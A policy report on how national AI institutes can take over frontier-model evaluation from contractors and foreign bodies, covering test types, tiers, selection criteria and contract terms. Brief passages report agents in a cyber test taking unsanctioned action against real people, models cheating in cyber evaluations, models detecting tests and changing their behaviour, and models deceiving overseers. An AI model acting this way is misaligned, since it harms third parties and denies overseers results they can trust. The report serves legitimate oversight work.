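# Transferring frontier AI model evaluation from external evaluators to national AI institutes

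## What frontier model evaluation involves and who does it now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time. Before a developer releases one, a government may want to know whether the model could help someone break into a hospital network or make a chemical weapon, and whether the developer's safeguards (trained refusals, filters and other measures against harmful help) would prevent that. It can find out through an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. But few governments employ people who can run one. Most of those people work for the developers, for a small number of non-profits and security firms, or for another country's government.

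Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to close that gap. A national AI institute is a state body that tests or studies advanced AI, whether it is called a safety institute, security institute, centre or office. The United Kingdom and the United States created the first two in November 2023; the British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). A new institute is likely to rely on external evaluators. An external evaluator is any tester outside both the institute and the model's developer, such as a contractor, a non-profit or a foreign government body. Capacity transfer is the process by which the institute becomes able to run and interpret evaluations that others previously ran for it.

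The fullest public description of the work is still AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024. AISI uses "third-party evaluators" to mean anyone independent of the developer, including itself, so the term is broader than "external evaluator". One reason it gives for state testing is that a government body can use its knowledge of national-security threats to design tests, an advantage no contractor can match. AISI considered the science too young for a test to certify a model as safe, and described an evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

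### Four kinds of test

Automated question sets are the cheapest kind of evaluation. Evaluators ask a model hundreds of questions, such as why a laboratory procedure failed and how to fix it, and an autograder (a language model that scores answers against a rubric written by experts) marks the replies. AISI calibrates its autograders against marks from human experts. In one joint exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, wrote 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages and tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The same exercise covered more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts but only 40 tasks in which the model had to act, which gives a rough idea of how much more labour such tasks take. AISI warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because question sets don't reflect how people use models.

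In an agent task, the model uses tools to pursue a goal. Evaluators run it inside a scaffold, which is software that supplies the tools, a prompting procedure and a way to recover from errors. Commonly, they hide a "flag" in a target computer and score the task automatically by whether the model finds it. For larger tests of hacking ability, they use a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new range, Zero Energy, an enterprise network with no intentionally planted route to compromise. The model started on one machine without credentials for the company's domains and had to gain administrative control of the research domain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed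 every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

In expert red teaming, specialists question a model by hand. They may take the model through the known steps of a particular crime and judge how much it helps with each one, or start with only a goal (AISI's example is "make a lot of money") and see how far the model gets. AISI values the depth of this work, but it is slow and covers few areas. Evaluators also usually try each scenario only once, so they tend to have no measure of how much a second attempt would differ.

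Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people. In the simplest version, two groups of similar skill attempt the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. The method was part of the UK plan from the start. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from early 2024, proposes such studies to show what models add to the abilities of bad actors. These studies take too long to run in every domain, so their main use is to establish what level of capability should cause concern. Evaluators can then watch for that level with quicker automated tests.

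These results mean little without a baseline and a serious attempt at elicitation. A human baseline is the score that people of stated skill reach on the same tasks; evaluators also compare new models with older ones. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, settings or further training. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit a model's full ability. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if evaluators tune their prompts on the tasks they later score, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. AISI reported in a mid-2026 blog post that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress, so two competent teams can disagree about the same model because one let it run for longer.

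### Tiers and durations

Developers rarely give evaluators much time between granting access to a model and releasing it. AISI responded in October 2024 by testing in three tiers, using the quick tests to decide whether the slow ones were necessary.

| Tier | Work | What triggers it | Duration AISI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | First pass | A few days of testing; 1 to 2 weeks end to end, with quality assurance and reporting |
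| 2, standard | Elicitation by hand, new attack strategies, some expert red teaming | A Tier 1 result suggesting a relevant gain over earlier models in a domain of concern | 1 to 2 weeks of testing |
| 3, elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes a human uplift study | A large jump in capability, or worrying Tier 2 findings | Several weeks |

Only the first row includes time for checking and writing up the results. The rows add up to a month or more of testing for a model that triggers all three tiers in sequence, before any review of the later results. To save time in the testing window, AISI staff wrote and approved the method, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before they received the model.

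The scheme depends on Tier 1 because if a light test misses a dangerous ability, nobody runs the heavier ones. AISI listed this as an open scientific question. An institute that took over only the automated tests and left the rest with its contractor would have the same weakness, since its own screening would determine when the contractor did any testing.

It is unclear whether AISI still works this way. It called the tiers a "pilot" and a work in progress, and no title or summary on its blog from then until late October 2026 mentions them. Agent tests have also grown longer. The median attempt by GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy took nearly two days, and although evaluators can run attempts in parallel, "a few days" now looks tight for a first pass that includes such a range. The 2024 durations are safer to use as a lower bound for planning than as a description of current practice.

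### The parts of capacity

Evaluating frontier models requires people, tools and test sets, secure computing, model access, and the judgement to interpret results. An institute can be strong in one of these and have almost nothing in another.

Evaluation staff include engineers who build and run the tests, and specialists in biology, chemistry or network security who write rubrics and question models by hand. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and, according to its *About* page, more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026.

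Tools are the easiest part to obtain. AISI has offered Inspect, the software it uses to write its tests, for free since 2024, and in June 2026 it released more of its research software as an Engineering Playbook. An institute also needs private test sets, which are harder to obtain. It cannot download them, because evaluators keep them unpublished so that developers cannot train models on them.

Secure computing protects the developer's unreleased model and the institute's sensitive material. It also has to contain the model during the test. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made since and the work that remained.

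Model access means permission to test a model before release, preferably including a version with the safeguards switched off. In Britain, access depends on the developers' consent, although the minister responsible has declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

Judging what a result means is the part of evaluation that is hardest to see from outside. Two models got perfect scores in Zero Energy, but the evaluators had switched the safeguards off, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result a significant step up but, according to Help Net Security, warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably compromise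 any hardened organisation. A minister who saw only the scores could not have reached that conclusion. Someone also has to read the record of what an agent did before deciding what a pass means. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent testing, told the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that a check on whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made on the way.

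### Who tests now

AISI is the most developed of the state bodies. It tests leading systems before and after release and shares its findings with companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It also buys outside help. The American security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, the NCSC helped review its design, and Irregular, another security firm, worked with AISI on how much compute a cyber test needs. Since even the best-staffed institute uses contractors, a complete transfer would not necessarily end their involvement.

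The American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since October 2026, though most documents about it still use the name CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing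 before release.

It is harder to judge how much the centre can do at present. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST has, however, announced a set of key practices from the centre, under its new name, on handling incidents during training and evaluation. This guidance gives a foreign government no information about how a particular model performed.

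The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is unusual in having legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine providers that do not comply.

The newer institutes are smaller and are housed in different kinds of organizations. Japan's is part of a government information technology agency and has roughly two dozen staff. South Korea's belongs to a state electronics research institute and Singapore's to a university. Canada and Australia placed theirs in their industry ministries, while India spreads the work across universities and private partners. The question of transfer is most pressing for these countries because the outside bodies they might rely on are much larger than their own institutes.

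The best-known evaluators outside government began as non-profits. METR, in California, measures how well models carry out long technical tasks. Its most recent survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers the abilities of public models that could speed up AI research, and finds them increasingly hard to measure. Apollo Research, in London, specialises in whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. Commercial firms do similar work, including Gray Swan, which publishes a comparison of leading models on 17 criteria, 12 of them added with the chip maker Nvidia. One of Nvidia's own models had among the worst results on resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, with attacks succeeding 94.3% of the time, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. All of these groups depend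 on developers for anything beyond public access, and developers can limit that access or stop using an evaluator altogether.

### The International Network

The state bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Slides from Korea AISI show that the United States chaired the network at first, but that the chair was unsettled after the Paris summit in February 2025 until July. In December 2025 the members adopted the present name and made Britain coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

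The Network is useful to a new institute mainly for practice in testing. Its members have tested models together in several rounds. The United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan led the first, which used Singapore's testing software, Moonshot, alongside Inspect. A round in July 2025 dealt with agents and covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. In February 2026 the Network published its members' points of agreement on automated testing, which NIST also presented in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The Network published its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that July. Members were still raising open questions about how to evaluate agents at the Seoul meeting that month (AISI, 2026).

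The common guidance is most developed for the cheapest kind of test, and members still differ on the rest. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to AISI but objected that British and American methods do not match. An institute that learns its methods from one partner will probably inherit that partner's choices, some of which will be open to dispute.

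### Taking over from a contractor or from another state

No government seems to have published a full account of either kind of handover, so the following is inferred from the bodies' mandates and agreements.

A government that hires a contractor or a non-profit can require code, rubrics and staff training in the contract, and can switch suppliers if the work is poor. But a firm loses business if it teaches the government to run evaluations itself, and it may also work for the developers whose models it tests. Its access to unreleased models may depend on its own agreement with a developer, and that access would not transfer to the institute with the software.

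A foreign institute has no fees to lose by sharing its work, so it may share generously. In their April 2024 partnership, Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly, share research and model access, and exchange expert staff. Agreements vary considerably, however. According to AISI's summary, its May 2026 agreement with the Australian institute covers best practice in evaluation and the sharing of research findings, which falls well short of handing over tests. A foreign institute probably cannot share some of what it knows, because detailed work on how an attack might unfold often draws on secret information about the people who might attempt it.

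A foreign institute also answers to its own government. NIST gives CAISI the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A country that wanted evaluations to help it regulate American models would be asking for help from a body instructed to resist that use. Priorities and people can change quickly, too. CAISI's director lasted only days in April 2026, and his successor resigned within months. A government can require continuity of staff in a contract with a firm, with penalties for breach, but it has no comparable control over another state's appointments.

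## Deciding which tests a national institute should run itself

An institute has four choices for each type of test that outside evaluators did for it. It can run the test with its own staff, buy it from a contractor or non-profit, or run it jointly with another institute, dividing the tasks and pooling the results. It can also choose reliance, which means accepting another body's result instead of repeating the test.

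Running a test itself usually costs an institute the most, because it has to pay its specialists between models as well as during them, but this is the only option that leaves it able to do the whole test. If the institute buys a test, it gets a report and whatever else the contract secures. A joint test gives it practice in its own share of the work and little in the rest. Relying on someone else's results is cheap, though the institute still needs someone who can read a result and notice when it doesn't support the conclusion.

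Institutes can also split a test, for example by writing the scenarios and paying a firm to run them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, money and model access a test needs. Among the twelve African evaluation projects in the study, none of the teams with only design authority had more than partial independence. The paper acknowledges that this follows partly from its definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The finding still matters to a government that plans to design tests but rely on another organisation's infrastructure to run them.

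### Six criteria

Classified knowledge matters most for tests of deliberate misuse. Evaluators need a risk model, which describes step by step how a capability, such as writing a certain kind of code, could lead to a harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. AISI notes that detailed risk models often depend on secret information. Government staff are therefore best suited to write the scenarios and judge the answers, even if others carry out the steps in between.

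Conflicts of interest matter when an institute chooses a supplier. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that financial relationships and institutional incentives should not determine which evidence evaluators consider or what they report. It also says that bias can affect what experts notice even when they don't intend it. This standard doesn't necessarily rule out a firm that also works for developers, but the institute should know who else pays the firm before letting it decide which failures are worth reporting. Foreign institutes have interests too, since their governments may want to protect their own AI companies.

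Whether an institute should run a test itself or buy it depends largely on how often the test has to be repeated. In 2024 AISI suggested testing again when a model passes the previous best during training, when a developer adds something like web search to a released model, and when outsiders discover new ways to get more out of it. A test repeated on all those occasions can keep a permanent team busy. It makes more sense to buy human uplift studies, since one every year or two wouldn't give such a team enough work.

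*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI full time. It puts AISI's annual funding at £66 million and the American centre's resources well below that. Conventional security auditing is a mature trade, so an institute that wants someone to try to break into a network can hire a firm without competing for the same few hundred people.

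A national institute has more reason to run a test itself when the test depends on local languages or infrastructure. Adan and colleagues note that when the International Network tested agents jointly in 2025, autograders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A foreign institute could run a test in Kiswahili without realising that the scores were wrong. A test built around a country's own power or hospital systems also needs people who know those systems. Some countries have people with the right knowledge but lack the computers, which may lead them to choose a joint test.

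The last criterion is how much harm an outside supplier's withdrawal would cause. The harm is greatest when the supplier has access that nobody else can get and leaves shortly before a release. Governments can cause a withdrawal as easily as firms can. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that in September 2026 the Trump administration asked the two companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. The administration has since reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

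These criteria often conflict. Classified knowledge and the harm from withdrawal deserve the most weight, because mistakes about them are hard to repair. Scarcity then limits how many tests an institute can run, even if the other criteria favour running more.

### The criteria applied

The ratings in the table are the author's own judgements, made by applying the criteria to a medium-sized country with a young institute and one trusted partner abroad. A country with a large intelligence service or no close ally would reach different ratings.

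| Test | Classified knowledge | Supplier conflicts | Recurrence | Expert scarcity | Local content | Harm if supplier withdraws | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | High | Medium | Each major model | High | Low | High | Run the scenario writing and judging; join with a partner for the rest |
| Cyber attack | High | Medium | Each major model or upgrade | Medium | Medium | High | Run; buy help to build cyber ranges |
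| Autonomous behaviour | Low | Medium | Each major model | High | Low | Medium | Rely; join later |
| Safeguards | Medium | High | Each change to the model or its filters | Medium | Medium | Low | Buy the first round; run the repeats |
| Persuasion | Low | Medium | Occasional | Medium | High | Low | Join, with local participants |
| Performance in national languages | Low | Low | Each widely used model | Low at home | High | High | Run |

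Cyber testing is a better candidate for early takeover than chemical and biological testing, although both draw on secret information. The runs are cheap, as Zero Energy showed, and institutes can recruit from the wider security industry. The difficulty is breadth, because AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another. A low score in one area is therefore weak evidence of a low score in others, and an institute that built only one range would overestimate how much its results showed.

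The case for relying on external evaluators is clearest for tests of autonomous behaviour. A model that deceives its overseers in one country will probably do so in another, and the few specialists who test for this already publish much of their work. But they depend on developers for access, so the institute should aim to join the work once it has the staff.

Safeguard tests need repeating because developers can change filters at any time. The institute can buy the first round of attacks from a specialist firm and then repeat them itself on the public version of the product, without special access. It should be wary of leaving the repeats to a firm that sells the same service to the developer. Persuasion tests need human participants and depend on local politics, so institutes with small budgets can learn more from a shared design with participants in each country than from separate national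 studies.

National-language testing is the only type of test listed where a small institute may have an advantage over a large one, and a modest version doesn't need much money. Adan and colleagues describe a South African team that built and ran a language benchmark without external funding, using its university's hardware and some rented computing, though relying on volunteers limited the scale. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 hours of processor time on advanced chips for a study of speech recognition. Both tasks were simpler than a safety test of a frontier agent. Translating English questions costs even less, but the translation can affect the scores. AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, adapted many of its tasks from English, so a low score may reflect the adaptation as much as the model.

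### For and against testing at home

Independence is usually the first argument for domestic capacity. An evaluator without conflicts of interest can choose which risks to examine and can check a company's claims about its own model, which AISI thinks supports public confidence. But state ownership doesn't guarantee independence. Adan and colleagues define it as the freedom to choose methods, interpret results and publish them without undue influence from developers or infrastructure providers. They also require the ability to repeat tests and the means to continue over time. An institute that tests only with a developer's consent falls short of that definition, and its own ministers may also put pressure on it. It does, however, have less to lose commercially from an unwelcome finding than a contractor whose next job depends on the developer.

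Access to national security knowledge is a strong reason for an institute to run the tests that draw on it, but most tests do not. This reason is weaker for small states, whose allies may know far more about weapons programmes than they do. A government can get some of the same benefit by clearing a contractor's staff to see secret material, but it then depends on that contractor.

Being able to question developers' claims is, on balance, the best reason for a national institute to build its own evaluation capacity. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats independent evaluation as a condition of all oversight, because whoever oversees a system has to be able to judge it. A government without evaluators must take both developers' safety reports and outside evaluators' reports on trust. There is a sound case for first hiring a few people to read these reports critically,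 since someone who understands elicitation can spot a weak test without repeating it. Sceptics can argue that such readers would be enough, but they can only question the tests that somebody chose to run, and it is hard to learn what goes wrong in an evaluation without having run a few.

Tests help little if nobody can act on the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that these governments set up their institutes to measure and advise, without the authority to act on what they find, and that attaching consequences to the results would require a change of mandate. A government in that position should decide what a bad result would lead to before it pays for more tests.

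The first argument against duplicating tests is that qualified staff are scarce. If ten institutes each recruit a full team from a pool of a few hundred people, they will mostly take them from one another and from the non-profits they rely on. But the pool can grow, and some of the work needs different people. Someone who can judge a model's Kiswahili, or who knows a country's electricity grid, would probably not otherwise have joined a non-profit evaluator such as METR. The argument is strongest for tests where every institute would need the same specialists, such as tests of autonomous behaviour.

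Repeated testing also burdens developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that companies won't want to give access in many tailored ways, supply the same information repeatedly, or wait through rounds of evaluation that yield the same evidence. If ten institutes ran AISI's lightest tier one after another, at one to two weeks each, they would need ten to twenty weeks. They could avoid most of that delay by testing in parallel through one agreed form of access. Some repetition is still useful. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, supports sharing to avoid needless duplication but warns that eliminating duplication could produce a research "monoculture". On that view, more than one institute should scrutinise some of the results and methods because the field is so young.

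The most serious objection is that a weak test can be worse than none, because a minister may wrongly take a low score to mean that a model is safe. A new institute is likely to begin with automated tests, and AISI had low confidence that its lightest tier showed a model's full capabilities. Rost adds that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and that even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this.

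Such a model can also mislead an experienced evaluator, however, and every country that relied on that evaluator would then accept the same mistaken result. Separate tests built in different ways might at least disagree. This doesn't justify a poorly run test, but it weakens the argument that countries avoid false comfort by leaving evaluation to the largest institute.

The arguments support a small permanent team in every institute, able to read other people's evaluations and occasionally repeat one. They support full testing capacity only in areas where secrets, local knowledge or the risk of losing a supplier justify the expense.

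### What reliance requires

Many governments will rely on other people's evaluation results before they can check them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly at institutions in Beijing, assessed public information on 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation. It calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", which is roughly what a country needs when it relies on others' results.

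To compare results, an institute that relies on another tester has to know which version of the model the tester used, whether the safeguards were on, which tools the model had, how many attempts it got and how much compute each attempt could use. The institute also needs the human baseline, including who took part. Otherwise it can't tell whether two scores differ because of the models or because of the tests.

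To check another evaluator's result, an institute should ask for a list of known faults in the set-up (such as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy), a sample of the records of what the model did, and figures on how often the autograder agreed with human markers in each language, as well as a description of the method.

Testers have good reasons to withhold some of this. A private test set loses its value as copies spread, and in 2024 AISI was still looking for a level of disclosure that would let developers trust its results without revealing its full method. Institutes face the same problem with each other. An institute relying on another's results could send two or three people to read the records and rerun a handful of tasks on the tester's machines, so the test set never leaves the building.

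Both sides should agree on rules for handling sensitive findings before the first test. AISI gives each group of staff only the information its role requires, and uses a separate code name for each main company and each pre-deployment exercise. A partner that circulated the findings freely around its ministry would undo that protection. The rules should settle who may read a result, whether the developer has to consent, and when the partner may warn its own hospitals or network operators. They should also set when a result expires, because it describes one version of a model, which the developer may replace within months.

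### What Britain and the United States might share

Thurnherr has made the most detailed proposal on what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the Network. It sorts information by whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security, and by whether the material is sensitive or belongs to a company.

| Proposed treatment | Information | Main reason |
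|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on building an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, test software such as Inspect, definitions of AI incidents | Builds other institutes' capacity at little risk |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, forecasts of capabilities, results shared after a model's release | Useful to partners, but a leak could help someone misuse a model, and developers may object |
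| Withhold from the Network for now | Results and model access before release, model weights and other company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | A leak could help rivals or attackers and cost the institute its developers' trust |

The proposal is sensible for the country that holds the information, but it restricts the material most useful to a country that plans to rely on that information. Detailed methods, which the second country needs to check a result, are shared only case by case. Pre-release results, which it needs in order to prepare, don't reach the Network at all. It would get good tools and standards, but it might learn about a dangerous capability only after the public had access to the model.

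Thurnherr's proposal allows for sharing withheld material bilaterally with trusted allies, so a country that wants early results should seek its own agreement with Britain or the United States rather than expect to get them through membership of the Network. It will probably also need the developers' consent. One reason for caution is that institutes without legal powers depend on developers' goodwill. This reason would weaken, as the proposal acknowledges, if governments could compel disclosure, but the risk from leaked methods would remain.

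### A shared institute for Africa

Countries that can't afford a full institute could pool their resources. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dedicated institute for the whole continent. It would test locally developed models, study the risks AI poses in the region and set up local teams to work on particular problems, such as the manipulation of public opinion. It would also seek access to advanced computing to evaluate frontier models, and represent African priorities in international discussions. The paper also proposes test suites covering more than 25 African languages.

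Of the 41 African countries in the index that Segun and colleagues use, only 11 had any evidence of activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, although data collection ended in November 2023. Less than 1% of the world's supercomputers are in Africa. Kenya has since gone further than its neighbours. According to Adan and colleagues, its institute now has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate of several years, but there is no public record of dedicated computing. The proposal for a continental institute includes no budget, staff numbers or host country.

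A continental institute's choice of host country could matter a great deal. When the Network tested agents in 2025, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institutes ran them and supplied the scoring tools. The public record doesn't show whether Kenya chose that role, and Adan and colleagues point out that Canada, a much richer country, has no record of running models in the joint exercises either. A continental institute could easily repeat this arrangement, with the host running the models and the other members supplying translations.

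Their conditions for fair pooling would help prevent that. Each member would lead the testing for at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including the scoring, and would receive model access and computing power directly, under written terms lasting several years. The conditions would also require validating the autograder in every language. Members could publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped build.

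Members pool computing because most can't afford their own, so the condition that each has direct computing is hard to meet. A shared cluster might still satisfy it if each member had guaranteed hours that the host couldn't withdraw, because Adan and colleagues judge control partly by whether a provider can take the resource away. Money alone wouldn't be enough. One study they examined used ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer-grade processor, yet no African institution designed it or did the analysis.

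By the criteria above, a shared institute should begin with tests of language performance and of locally important fraud and disinformation, and rely on others for chemical, biological and autonomous-behaviour tests. Getting access to models before release would be harder. None of the five African benchmarking projects documented such access, so their evidence came after developers had decided to release. Segun and colleagues also propose an annual African Union forum that would negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all its members, and early access for the shared institute would be an obvious request.

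## Contracting external evaluators so that their work can be taken over

Under an ordinary testing contract, a firm examines a model and has to give the institute only a report. Suppose the firm reports that the model solved 62 of 200 hacking tasks. Six months later the developer releases a new version, and the institute wants to know whether it is more dangerous. The institute doesn't have the tasks. It could write 200 of its own, but the two scores would not be comparable, because it wouldn't know how long the firm let the old model run, which tools the model had, or what counted as a solution. The institute therefore has to hire the firm again.

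The institute also cannot check the first result from a report alone. A score of 62 out of 200 does not show how many of the 138 failures were tasks the model could not do and how many happened because the firm's software crashed.

Before writing the tender, an institute should decide which tests it intends to run itself, and require the contractor to hand over its working materials for those tests. This will probably make them more expensive, since the contractor is giving up repeat business. For tests the institute expects to keep buying, such as human uplift studies, a good report and the underlying records may be enough.

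### What the contractor has to hand over

No government seems to have published a template contract for taking over frontier AI evaluations. The requirements below are based on what a second team would need to repeat a test and understand any difference in the result.

| Deliverable | What the contract should specify | What the institute can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The scaffold, scoring scripts and target systems, with version numbers for all outside software, in a repository the institute controls from the first day | Run the test |
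| Private test sets | Every task and answer, including unused ones, and a list of everyone who has seen them | Give a later model the same test |
| Rubrics | The scoring rules, the autograder's prompts and the human marks that calibrated it | Tell a change in the model from a change in the marking |
| Raw transcripts | The full record of every attempt, including discarded ones | Look for cheating, crashes and refusals |
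| Elicitation records | Every prompt, tool, setting and compute limit the contractor tried, with the results | Judge how hard the contractor tried |
| Rights | Permission to modify and reuse everything, and to pass it to other contractors and partner institutes, with no end date | Update the test or change supplier |
| Staff training | Named institute staff who run the test with the contractor, then without help | Run the test after the contractor leaves |
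| Dated exit | A handover date well before the contract ends, and a paid period of support afterwards | Get gaps filled while the contractor still has a duty to fill them |

Elicitation records are easy to forget because contractors have little reason to keep failed attempts. With these records, the institute can avoid repeating those failures and check whether the contractor tuned its prompts on the same tasks it later scored.

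The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the British ministry that houses AISI, used some of these terms in a contract with the research organisation RAND Europe, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025). RAND Europe was to develop ways to monitor the risks of AI in critical national infrastructure, for up to £350,000. The work didn't involve testing models, but some of the terms would suit a contract that did. DSIT owns the intellectual property in all deliverables and decides whether to publish them. It ties payment to five dated deliverables, and RAND Europe must involve the eventual users, such as regulators, in designing and validating the methods.

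A contract that gives the institute ownership of "all deliverables" covers only what it lists as deliverables. Under that wording, the contractor could hand over a report and a set of tasks but keep the transcripts and failed prompts as its own working papers, so the institute has to list those materials by name. The institute also needs separate terms for anything the contractor built before the contract began. The contractor will rarely sell such material outright, but it may grant a permanent licence to use and change it.

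DSIT gave RAND Europe 30 days from the start of the contract to write an exit plan of no more than two pages. Asking for the plan early makes sense, because the buyer can still influence how the contractor organises its work. Two pages might be enough for a six-month research project, but they would hardly cover the software, accounts and people behind a suite of agent tests. The final toolkit was due on 29 June 2026 and the contract expired on 5 July. That left six days to find anything missing, whereas an institute taking over a test would need months.

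Standard exit terms may not suit a buyer that plans to do the work itself. Contracts Finder's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)*, from the same government purchasing system, requires proposals for giving the buyer or a "Replacement Supplier" the documentation needed for continued use, but the proposals for training concern only the Replacement Supplier's staff. An institute should check that the definition of "Replacement Supplier" includes itself, since otherwise it might have no claim to training. It should also ask for a commitment to train its staff, which is stronger than a duty to make proposals.

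Training matters because much of an evaluator's skill is never written down. An experienced tester can tell from a transcript when a model has misread an instruction or a target computer has stopped responding. Institute staff can learn this by reading transcripts alongside the contractor's staff and running the last few evaluations themselves while the contractor watches. The contract should allow for a second round of training in case the first trainees leave, and should not bar the institute from hiring the contractor's staff.

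The institute could hold back part of the fee, perhaps a fifth, until its own staff have installed the test and reproduced an agreed sample of the results. This would give the contractor a reason to write clear instructions.

### The EU tender

The EU AI Office has made the largest public purchase of this kind for which the subjects and some of the winners are known. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, has the same title as the law the Office helps to enforce. Under that law, the Commission can evaluate models and, through Article 93, ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. A developer that receives such a request has good reason to dispute the test behind it, so Commission officials need to be able to explain and repeat the test without relying on the contractor.

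The Commission had opened the tender by 2 May 2025, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that the tender is worth €9,080,000 and is divided into six lots. Five cover particular risks and the sixth covers software and computing for agent tests. Only some of the winners seem to have announced their selection. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, did so in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), and Technopolis Group, a consultancy, in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

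| Lot | Subject | Contractors confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | None |
| 3 | Loss of control | None |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor for red teaming; lead unconfirmed |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
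| 6 | Interface, cloud support and methods for agent tests | None |

An even split would give each lot about €1.5 million, or roughly €500,000 a year over three years. That isn't much for a consortium of six organisations that has to build new tests and carry out red teaming on request.

The five risk lots share a set of tasks, though their scope varies. In each, the contractor holds several workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. It then builds new evaluation tools "private to the Commission" and fits existing public tests into the same framework. It writes a standard procedure and reporting template, briefs the Office regularly on new models and incidents, and runs complex evaluations on demand.

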